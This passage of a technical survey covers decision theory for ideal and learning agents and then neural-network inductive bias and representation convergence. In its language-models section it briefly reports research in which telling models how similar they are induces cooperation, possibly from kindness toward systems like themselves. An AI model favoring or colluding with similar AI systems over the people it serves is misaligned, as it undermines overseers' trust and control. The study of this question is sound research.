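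Each of these rules needs further input. Causal theory needs a causal graph, and functional theory needs an account of what would follow if a function had an output that it logically can't have. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies, but approximate copies are harder. Evidential theory needs conditional probabilities, and according to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), nobody has formally explained how to assign them in Newcomb-like problems. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that the models in this debate are often under-specified and proposes structural equations, a standard tool of causal inference, as a common foundation.

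### Decisions over time

Most of the philosophical debate concerns single choices, but AIXI plans a long series of actions. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways to extend evidential theory to a series. An action-evidential agent with history $h$ predicts its next percept using $P(e\mid h,a)$, so it counts only its next action as evidence. A policy-evidential agent uses $P(e\mid h,a,\pi)$, so it also counts its planned later actions as evidence. Causal theory has only one extension, because an action that the agent sets by intervention is not evidence about the hidden state, whether the agent takes it now or later.

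Adding a doctor to the kitten case shows how the two evidential agents differ. A visit removes the parasite but lowers the agent's utility by 4. Without a visit, infected agents lose 10 and meet a kitten 20 percent of the time, while healthy agents always meet one. Both evidential agents plan not to pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent calculates that if it skips the doctor, it has a 40 percent chance of both being infected and meeting no kitten. Skipping is then worth about −4.3, so it goes to the doctor, which is worth −4. The policy-evidential agent also treats its plan not to pet as evidence that it is healthy. This lowers that chance to 32 percent and raises the value of skipping to about −3.5, so it stays at home.

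That result depends on the probabilities the agent's model gives to actions that affect nothing. The agent has to act in the second step even when no kitten has appeared, and the model gives each of its two idle actions a probability of 50 percent. Conditioning on the policy therefore halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, which are the bad ones. If the model gave the planned idle action a probability of 70 percent, skipping the doctor would be worth −4.3 for the policy-evidential agent too, so it would go to the doctor.

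Causal decision theory also depends on where the modeler places uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues point out that we can move uncertainty from the hidden state into the randomness of the environment without changing the probability of anything the agent can observe. Both evidential agents act as before, but if we move all of the uncertainty, the causal agent acts like the action-evidential one. The researchers know of no general principle for where the uncertainty belongs, so two causal agents that make identical forecasts may choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

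AIXI doesn't update its hypotheses on its own actions, so Wyeth and Hutter call its mixture explicitly causal, unlike joint AIXI's. They also describe a third mixture, which always gives percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either of the others gives them. This mixture appears to give some weight to both theories, but it adjusts those weights by causal standards.

### Evidential choice with a reflective oracle

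Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines action-evidential choice with a universal mixture $\xi$ over whole histories, actions included, that programs with a reflective oracle can generate. The agent picks

$$a\in\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\text{discounted future reward}\mid h,a\bigr].$$

As with reflective AIXI, the oracle lets the agent learn to predict itself. Like Self-AIXI, the agent optimizes only its next action. Wyeth chose this design because an embedded agent can't assume that it will control its future actions. For example, a robot might clean up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, whereas Wyeth's agent can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

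The same caution can make the agent distrust itself without reason, as Self-AIXI did in the button example. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" version, an excellent swimmer never sets out for another island because it fears it might choose to drown once in the water. An agent that planned all its actions in advance would set out at once, but it would also walk into the radiation.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices comes close to the best possible value. According to a note now in the essay, the proof fails because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take. Wyeth suspects the theorem is false as stated but may be repairable with a more cooperative kind of oracle. How the agent would play against copies of itself is also an open question.

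### Is the richer agent the rational one?

Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4 percent of philosophers favored taking both boxes and 21.3 percent favored taking one. They favor taking one box themselves, arguing that what counts is "whether you win". People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand.

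Causal theorists reply that this compares people who faced different boxes. Anyone facing a full box gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only that one. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that people who take one box mostly end up rich, but denies that this makes their choice rational, since the predictor is rewarding people for being irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair only if it rewards how agents decide rather than what they choose. If a predictor paid agents for using the rule "pick the alphabetically first option", their winnings would not be evidence for alphabetical decision theory. Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, and any agent is free to take one. They also reject the appeal to what is best with the boxes held fixed, because decision theories differ on what to hold fixed. Functional decision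 theory holds fixed the link between choice and prediction, and by that standard taking both boxes is worse.

Much of this dispute is about the word "rational". Both sides agree that before the prediction, it is better to be the kind of agent who takes one box. Someone designing an agent usually does so before the prediction, so the argument from wealth is stronger as advice about design than as a judgment of someone already facing the boxes. Even for a designer, the best choice depends on which predictors the agent will meet and what they react to.

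### Exploiting an agent's theory

Another way to choose between decision theories is to look for one that nobody can exploit. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each and lets a customer buy at most one. She has put $3 in every box she predicted the customer wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so a causal agent always considers one of them worth at least $1.50 and buys it. On average it gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for its dollar. If the seller offers beforehand to cancel the sale for 20 cents, a causal agent that foresees its average loss of 25 cents will pay, and so loses money for certain.

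Causal decision theorists' best reply is that the agent could toss a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, the box the agent buys contains $3 at least half the time, and the agent profits on average. So the exploit works only against agents that can't randomize or whose random choices the seller can predict. A computer program that relies on pseudorandom numbers may be vulnerable if the seller has a copy of it.

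Evidential agents are exploitable too. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, an honest predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. She sends a letter demanding $1,000 if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or if it has termites and the owner will refuse, and otherwise sends nothing. Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. If 1 percent of houses have termites, being disposed to pay doesn't change that rate, but it costs owners $990 on average because they receive the letter whenever their house is sound. The defense that worked in the kitten case doesn't help here, because the agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

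Causal and functional agents both refuse. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present further counterexamples to causal theory and to evidential theory, and argue that functional theory handles both sets. But the updateless agent also hands over $100 in the counterfactual mugging, knowing that it will get nothing back. Its defenders don't count this as exploitation because the policy was profitable in expectation before the coin toss. So whether an agent has been exploited depends on when we judge its losses, and the theories disagree about when to do so.

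### Theories that endorse themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct theory should recommend its own use. Causal decision theory often fails this test. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the prediction hasn't been made yet, because it values signing and then taking one box at $700,000 and not signing at $501,000. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract, but it fails a similar test when it can look into the opaque box before choosing. It would take both boxes after seeing the contents, so it refuses to look, even for free.

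Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to stop being rational. This is consistent because signing the contract causes the predictor to fill the box, while leaving $1,000 behind afterwards causes nothing good.

Self-endorsement wouldn't single out one ideal agent. A causal agent that rewrites itself on Monday has a reason to cooperate with predictors who examine it from Monday on, but not with one who made her prediction on Sunday. An otherwise identical agent that rewrites itself on Saturday would cooperate with her. The two can treat Sunday's predictor differently forever, each endorsing its own rule. An updateless agent avoids this by evaluating every choice from its prior, but this makes its behavior depend even more on that prior.

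### How much risk to accept

All four theories maximize an expected value, and some philosophers reject that too. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) lets agents differ in how much they care about the chance of doing well, over and above how much they value each outcome. Each agent has a risk function $r$ that rises from 0 to 1, and for non-negative utilities a gamble is worth

$$\int_0^\infty r\bigl(P(u\ge b)\bigr)\,db .$$

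This is ordinary expected utility when $r(p)=p$, and the agent is cautious when $r(p)=p^2$. In the earlier example of AIXI's two levers, the left one pays 0.2 with probability 4/5 and the right one pays 1 with probability 1/5. Their expected values are 0.16 and 0.2, so an agent that maximizes expected utility pulls the right lever. The cautious agent values them at 0.128 and 0.04 and pulls the left one.

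The usual objection is that such agents can change their minds halfway through a plan and end up worse off. Buchak's defenders answer that an agent can evaluate the plan as a whole and stick to it. If they are right, the ideal agent has another free parameter that its beliefs and utilities do not determine.

### What learners converge to

An agent that learns by trial and error may never consider any of these arguments, but it still acts according to some decision theory. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments that react to an agent's policy as well as its actions. In their everyday example, other drivers cut off self-driving cars more often once they know that the cars are cautious.

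In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes one box, and puts 10 in the opaque box with that probability. Taking one box pays $10p$ on average, and taking both pays $10p+5$. Always taking one box earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. Yet a learner that keeps a running estimate of each action's value can't settle on taking one box. Whenever it tried both as an experiment, it would get about 15 instead of 10 and shift toward taking both, and the predictor would fill the opaque box less often.

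Bell and colleagues prove in general that if such a learner's values become accurate, its policy converges, and it ends up choosing only the actions it values most, then the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given that the agent has that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Without enough exploration, the guarantee weakens and a learner can get stuck taking only one box, which earns it more money in this problem.

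Some learners never converge to a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death waits in whichever of two cities he expects the agent to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but a common type of learner almost always picks the action it ranks highest, so it can't converge to that policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even learners that randomize more smoothly almost surely never converge.

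A small change to the predictor reverses the result for Newcomb's problem. If she predicts the learner's actual action with fixed accuracy, even when the learner is experimenting, then taking both boxes mostly pays $1,000 and taking one mostly pays $1,000,000. The learner then faces an ordinary learning problem and learns to take one box. The same algorithm therefore appears to follow causal or evidential decision theory depending on what the predictor can foresee.

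Which decision theory an agent follows also depends on how it learns. Bell and colleagues note that learners which assign values to whole policies usually find the policy that evidential theory recommends. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalizes environments that simulate the agent in hypothetical situations, and one-boxing is optimal in these environments. The bounded learners of *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* also generally act as evidential theory recommends. Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an overseer supplies the reward by scoring each action's expected utility, either the agent's theory or the overseer's may describe the resulting behavior, depending on the situation.

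### Language models

Language models learn from text in which people defend several of these theories. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test skill and have an agreed answer, while others ask for a view on points where decision theorists disagree. The models' answers to the second kind varied considerably, and those of more skilled models tended to favor evidential decision theory. This is a correlation among models trained on overlapping text, so it doesn't show that greater ability leads to evidential decision theory.

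*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures the similarity of two models as the share of questions of this kind that they answer the same way. One question is what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy, and another is whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. Two models that answer at random agree on about 34.1 percent of the questions. A high score doesn't imply a shared decision theory, because two skilled models will agree on the questions that have a correct answer even if their views differ.

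The study reports that telling models how similar they are can induce cooperation. A purely self-interested causal agent would defect in a single prisoner's dilemma whatever it learned about the other player, so this result fits evidential or functional reasoning better. It would also fit a model that is kinder to systems like itself. Revealing the other player's move first could distinguish kindness from evidential reasoning, because a self-interested evidential agent would defect once its own choice gave it no new evidence about that move.

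## Neural network inductive bias as a choice of reference machine

A language model is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs fit the data. Many functions fit any finite data set, and the network's inductive bias determines which of them training finds. In Solomonoff's theory, the reference machine determines how much weight each hypothesis that fits the data receives. If a network's design works like a reference machine, differently built systems start from different priors, and it matters how much of the difference remains after training.

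### Random parameters in place of random programs

Solomonoff's prior is the distribution of outputs that the reference machine produces from coin flips. A network has a similar distribution. We fix an architecture, draw parameters $\theta$ at random as if to begin training, and note which function $N_\theta$ the network computes. The prior probability of a function $f$ is

$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta}\,[\,N_\theta = f\,].$$

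The architecture corresponds to the reference machine and the parameters to the program. A function is probable if a large share of parameter settings produce it, much as a string is probable under Solomonoff's prior if it has a short program. Suppose 6 percent of settings produce $f$, 2 percent produce $g$, and both functions fit the data. If training picked a fitting setting at random, it would produce $f$ three times as often as $g$, no matter how many data points the two functions agreed on.

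The analogy is imperfect because a universal machine can run every program, while networks, as Musat notes, usually have bounded depth or memory and so cannot compute every function that a program can. Training cannot find a function that no parameter setting produces. Networks become universal if they apply the same layers in a loop with unlimited memory, or if they write out intermediate steps.

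Training also differs from Bayesian updating. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts one set of parameters in small steps that reduce the error and ends at a single function, not an average over all the functions that fit the data. The optimizer can therefore favor some functions over others, which makes it part of the reference machine as well. Solomonoff's regret bound holds for a mixture that contains every hypothesis, so it applies to a network only to the extent that the network behaves like such a mixture.

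### Simple functions in random networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured such a prior in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a problem small enough to sample. A Boolean function of seven bits outputs 0 or 1 for each of 128 possible inputs, so we can write it as a string of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}\approx 3.4\times10^{38}$ such functions. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded the function each setting produced.

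They measured a function's complexity $K$ with a Lempel–Ziv measure from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Lempel–Ziv compression shortens a string by building a dictionary of the pieces it contains. The measure depends on the number of words in that dictionary, so a repetitive string scores low. That paper had found that a function's probability falls at least exponentially as its complexity grows, roughly as $P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$ with constants $a$ and $b$. Its networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

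In ReLU networks, the bias toward simple functions hardly changes with the distribution of the random parameters, so researchers could not weaken it to test whether predictions got worse. Mingard and colleagues therefore mainly used tanh units, which have an S-shaped response. A tanh network with small random parameters has almost the same prior as a ReLU network, but its bias is weaker when the parameters are about eight times as large.

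Both versions of the network were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. About $1.8\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the unseen half. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network predicted the unseen half much better than the weakly biased one. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

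Even the weakly biased network gives each of the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the probability of an average one, but this isn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so if each function's probability falls as $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as probable as functions of complexity 20. The strongly biased network's prior is nearly flat across levels, whereas the weakly biased one mostly produces complex functions, and training could not make up for this.

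*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this work, compares training with Bayesian updating. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has about a $0.9^{64}\approx 0.1$ percent chance of fitting 64 random examples. Multiplying such probabilities by the prior predicts how complex the functions found by training should be, and the prediction closely matched the trained networks. On two standard image datasets, larger random parameters again led to worse predictions. Those networks are too big for the full calculation, so the evidence there is only that the pattern is similar.

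### Simplicity by whose measure?

Sterkenburg cites this work among recent attempts to explain deep learning with Solomonoff's theory, but draws on a different lesson from machine learning, that every learning algorithm relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. By Putnam's argument, this is also true of a trained network, because it is computable. Mingard and colleagues accept a version of this point, since their two networks and the random learner do equally badly when performance is averaged over all possible target functions.

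Calling the assumption "simplicity" doesn't make it universal. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out, any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, because we can describe an object of probability $p$ in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Every computable predictor therefore favors what is short in its own code. The experiments show that the code implicit in ordinary networks resembles Lempel–Ziv compression. This is still a real finding, because other networks could have a different code, as the tanh network with large parameters partly does.

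But Lempel–Ziv compression approximates Kolmogorov complexity poorly, because it finds repeated pieces and misses regularities that only a calculation would reveal, such as the digits of π. The functions in the experiment are also only 128 bits long. Compiler constants are usually far larger than that, so the invariance theorem places no useful limit on which of these functions count as simple. The results show that the prior favors regular strings, but they don't establish that it approximates a universal prior. Mingard and colleagues leave open whether the link to Solomonoff's theory is deep or superficial, and they expect simplicity to be one bias among many.

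### Changing the activation function

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately changed the bias. It replaced the ReLU with an activation function made of short straight segments, usually set by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from scratch with this function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the function to reduce the network's errors on unseen data. Each round uses new random starting parameters and a new split of the data, so that the resulting function also works for networks trained later.

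The search gained little on recognizing objects and digits in images. It ended near a smoothed ReLU already in wide use when it started from a ReLU. Starting from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that look nothing like a ReLU and do about as well. So more than one bias performed well even on a single task.

Other tasks favored more complex functions. When Teney and colleagues used the same images but trained networks to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new activation functions clearly beat the ReLU, and the better networks computed less smooth functions. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data by a series of yes-or-no tests, but learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between data sets. On one image task, two kinds of network had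 equal complexity but different accuracy, so the bias has dimensions that a complexity score doesn't capture.

Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at ReLU-like units by trial and error on image tasks. If so, they chose their reference machine partly by looking at data. That would explain why it suits image tasks, but it might not suit other tasks.

### Parity

Parity functions have very short programs but are hard for neural networks to learn. In one example, the output depends on whether a string of $d$ bits has an odd or even number of ones in a selected half of its positions, and the learner isn't told which positions. For $d=22$ there are 705,432 possible selections, so about 20 bits identify the correct one. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong selections. After 30 examples the chance that any wrong one survives is below one in a thousand,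 so a Bayesian who knew the form of the problem would need no more than 30 examples.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained two kinds of network on such functions: a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers. With 8,000 examples, the MLP reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits, but needed ten times as many to reach 22. The networks' implicit code evidently differs greatly from program length, at least once we include the optimizer.

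The two architectures also responded differently to more data. With 10,000 training steps, the transformer did best on 8,000 examples, when it too learned 16-bit parities. Given fresh examples at every step, it failed beyond 10 bits because it trained too slowly to fit even the examples it had seen. On 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity, it was still at chance after 10,000 steps but reached perfect accuracy when trained for 100,000. Whether it learned the function therefore depended on computing time as well as on its prior and the data.

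When Paren made some labels wrong, the transformer handled the noise better than the MLP, but the MLP was better at long parities. The contrast grew with larger data sets. Paren reports that Peters and colleagues also found that transformers learn well from noisy data when they compared them with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. But Peters and colleagues could also construct noisy data sets on which transformers fail. Paren's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and different training settings.

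### Training on random programs

Training might give ordinary networks a universal prior if they don't already have one. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The Bayesian mixture over those programs has the lowest average loss, so in theory the network learns to imitate Solomonoff's predictor.

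Programs may run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limit program length, running time and output length. They prove that the distribution of the data approaches a normalized version of Solomonoff's prior as these limits and the number of samples grow. The network then converges to the same prior if it can represent the predictor and training finds it. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

Here the choice of training data sets the reference machine. Many random programs print nothing of interest, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also drew programs from a non-uniform distribution, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Changing the distribution amounts to changing the machine, as with the biased coin in Sterkenburg's argument about simplicity. Two architectures that met all the assumptions would agree if they trained on the same random programs, but could disagree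 if their designers had used different programming languages.

In experiments, larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on random programs transferred what they had learned to other tasks. On sequences from random context trees, large transformers and LSTMs matched context tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such sequences. This match shows that networks can learn to act as Bayesian mixtures over a limited class, but not that they reach the universal mixture.

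### Rewarding short descriptions

Another approach changes what training minimizes. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, add up two costs, the bits needed to describe the network and the bits needed to describe the data with the network's help:

$$L = -\log_2 \alpha(\theta)\;-\;\log_2 p(\text{data}\mid\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is a prior over parameters. Suppose a rule takes 200 bits to describe and predicts every yes-or-no label perfectly, while guessing takes 10 bits to describe and costs one bit per label. For 100 labels guessing is cheaper, at 110 bits against 200. For 1,000 labels the rule wins, at 200 bits against 1,010. Under another prior the same rule might take 1,200 bits, and guessing would still win at 1,000 labels.

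Shaw and colleagues prove that some choices of $\alpha$ are optimal for transformers, meaning that as depth and memory grow without bound, the minimum total length comes within a constant of what any other such code achieves. In the proof, they set a transformer's parameters so that it imitates a Turing machine, and they store the program in extra input symbols. The result has the same form as the invariance theorem and the same limitation, which is that the constant depends on the choice of Turing machine.

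The guarantee also applies only to the minimum of the objective, which training may not find. Shaw and colleagues hand-built a solution to a small algorithmic task that scored well on their objective, but standard optimizers starting from random parameters did not find such solutions.

### Weight norm and program length

Ordinary training may already reward short programs. Engineers commonly shrink all parameters slightly at each step, a technique known as weight decay, which keeps the weight norm (the overall size of the parameters) small. Musat proves that for looped transformers whose parameters are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$, the smallest norm that computes a function $f$ satisfies

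$$\min_{\theta\,:\,N_\theta=f}\;\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of the parameters' absolute values raised to the power $p$, and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as $K(f)$ grows. A parameter of size $\delta$ adds 1 to the left side, and a parameter of zero adds nothing.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. To turn a network into a program, we list its $n$ nonzero parameters, using about $\log_2 n$ bits to record the position of each. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of which parameters are nonzero, so each nonzero parameter again carries about $\log_2 n$ bits. For a program of $2^{20}$ bits, roughly a million, the formula gives about 52,000 nonzero parameters of the smallest size.

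The theorem covers only the best possible parameters for networks with unlimited time and memory, not those gradient descent finds. It also requires the strength of the weight decay to match the complexity of the task. Because only the ratio converges, the theorem can't pick out a reference machine. An error of 1 percent on a million bits is 10,000 bits, enough to hide the differences between many machines.

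Musat also asked whether random parameters in such networks give a universal prior, as Mingard and colleagues' results might suggest, and found obstacles. Suppose we draw all parameters independently from the same distribution and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of nonzero parameters also grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network never outputs anything. Weighting functions directly by their smallest norm also fails, because the number of functions grows roughly as $2^K$ while the penalty grows only with $K/\log_2 K$, so the weights add up to infinity. A bias toward small norms can therefore lead to a short program at the optimum without giving the full prior Solomonoff's theory requires.

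### What more data can change

If two networks behave like Bayesian mixtures, the regret bound limits the total extra loss caused by the difference between their priors, so the extra loss per symbol shrinks as the data grow. For patterns that recur often in the data, such as how common words combine, large data sets should therefore remove most of the effect of the prior. In one small example, Paren's transformer and MLP both learned to use the more reliable of two noisy features once they had at least 80,000 examples, with the transformer's training time scaled to match.

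For inputs outside the data, only an inductive bias can favor one answer over another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example with functions from the numbers 0–18 to the same numbers. In the data, 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function $f(x)=x$ fits and predicts that 0 maps to 0, but $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, reduced modulo 19, also fits and predicts that 0 maps to 9. In all, $19^{16}$ functions fit, and exactly $19^{15}$ of them give each possible answer for 0.

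Learning the bias from earlier problems raises the same difficulty again, because the counting argument also applies to the sequence of problems. It still applies when the training sequences come from random programs. A network that fits all of them could make any predictions on new sequences, so good results there must come partly from the architecture and the optimizer.

In practice, new situations usually resemble old ones, and networks trained on much of the internet start a new task with a great deal of shared information. Two such networks may well generalize from it in the same way. If they do, it is because the same situations count as similar under both networks' inductive biases, since the data alone also permit other generalizations.

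Even a situation that the training distribution includes may be too rare to matter in training. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves this by replacing a network's next ten million forecasts with coin flips after an opening sequence that has a probability of one in a billion. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected training loss per sequence. But in an environment that always begins this way and then follows a fixed pattern, all ten million forecasts are useless. Averaged over environments weighted as in training, the extra error is of the same order as the extra loss, so a test that resembles the training data would not reveal the problem. Training on more examples of the rare case would correct it.

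As in the earlier lever examples, more data about actions already tried doesn't help predict the effects of untried ones. If a hospital has given drug A to every patient with a certain condition, a network's forecast for drug B in those patients depends on how it generalizes from other drugs and other patients, however many records it has. If networks choose the treatments themselves, their biases also determine which drugs they try, so networks with different biases can end up with different training data.

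## Do independently trained networks learn the same representations?

Networks with different inductive biases will still generalize alike if they treat the same situations as similar. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing the networks' internal representations. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, the input's representation, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. There is no reason to expect the seventh number in one network to match the seventh in another, so researchers compare how the points lie relative to one another within each network.

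### Two measures of similarity

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap is the simpler measure. For each input, we list its $k$ nearest inputs in each network and compute the fraction that the two lists share. We then average this fraction over all inputs.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, however far apart. We subtract the average representation from all of them and compute the inner product of each pair, which is large when both points lie far from the average in the same direction. This gives one matrix per network, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices:

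$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert} .$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Suppose two tiny networks represent each word by a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, so the overlap for $k=1$ is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because network A puts the vehicles between the animals and the fruit, while network B puts them at the far end. Conversely, if each group had a hundred members, shuffling the members within each group would scramble the neighbors but barely change CKA.

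### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even different kinds of input, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and texts are shadows cast by the world.

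Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which solved more tasks shared more neighbors with one another. They then gave vision models images from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbors it shared with the vision models, and more detailed captions raised the overlap further. The highest overlap was only 0.16, which is an average of 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten for each of 1,024 inputs. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbors. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

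They suggest three causes of convergence:

- Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few.
- A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Networks prefer simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to do so more strongly.

The second cause presupposes a single best representation, and the third works only if different networks count the same solutions as simple.

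A mathematical argument supports the idea for an idealized world. Suppose the world is a series of separate events, and each event has exactly one image and exactly one description. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Its best representation $f$ then satisfies

$$\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle=\log\frac{P(x,x')}{P(x)\,P(x')}+\text{constant},$$

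where $P(x,x')$ is the probability that $x$ and $x'$ occur together. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is $\log 8$ whether the network learns from images or from descriptions, so both kinds of network end up with the same inner products. The argument fails when an observation loses information. Huh and colleagues' own counterexample is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph.

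### How size inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

One source of inflated similarity scores is width, the number of activations in a layer. When a layer has many activations and the comparison uses few inputs, chance correlations add up. For unrelated representations, CKA grows roughly with the ratio of width to the number of inputs, and this ratio reached 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated. The chance level of neighbor overlap doesn't depend on width. It is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ nearest neighbors and $n$ inputs.

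Depth tends to raise the similarity score that two networks get by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

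Gröger and colleagues correct both effects with a permutation test.

1. Compute the score for all pairs of layers and take the maximum, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, and repeat the whole calculation, including the maximum. Do this many times.
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed, and report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$.

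With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 and a raw score of 0.20 becomes zero.

They applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbor overlap, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which inputs were neighbors, but not on how far apart the neighbors were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only to shared local neighborhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker one.

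### The dispute over calibration

The correction can remove a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that CKA's chance level differs between layers because it depends on how many dimensions each layer effectively uses. The threshold for a maximum over layers is set by the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer that best matches the other network.

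Suppose the best match scores 0.30 for a small language model and 0.40 for a large one. Chance gives at most 0.10 in any layer of the small model but 0.30 in one layer of the large model. The calibrated scores are then about 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model looks less similar even though its best match scores higher. Neighbor overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance level is the same in every layer.

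Shi and colleagues measured the effect in four families of language models. The trend here is the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only middle layers or only last layers, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. This weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't establish that it happens. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. When they normalized the activations differently, both CKA and neighbor overlap in the middle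 layers of BLOOMZ fell as model size increased. The evidence for shared neighborhoods therefore also depends on the protocol.

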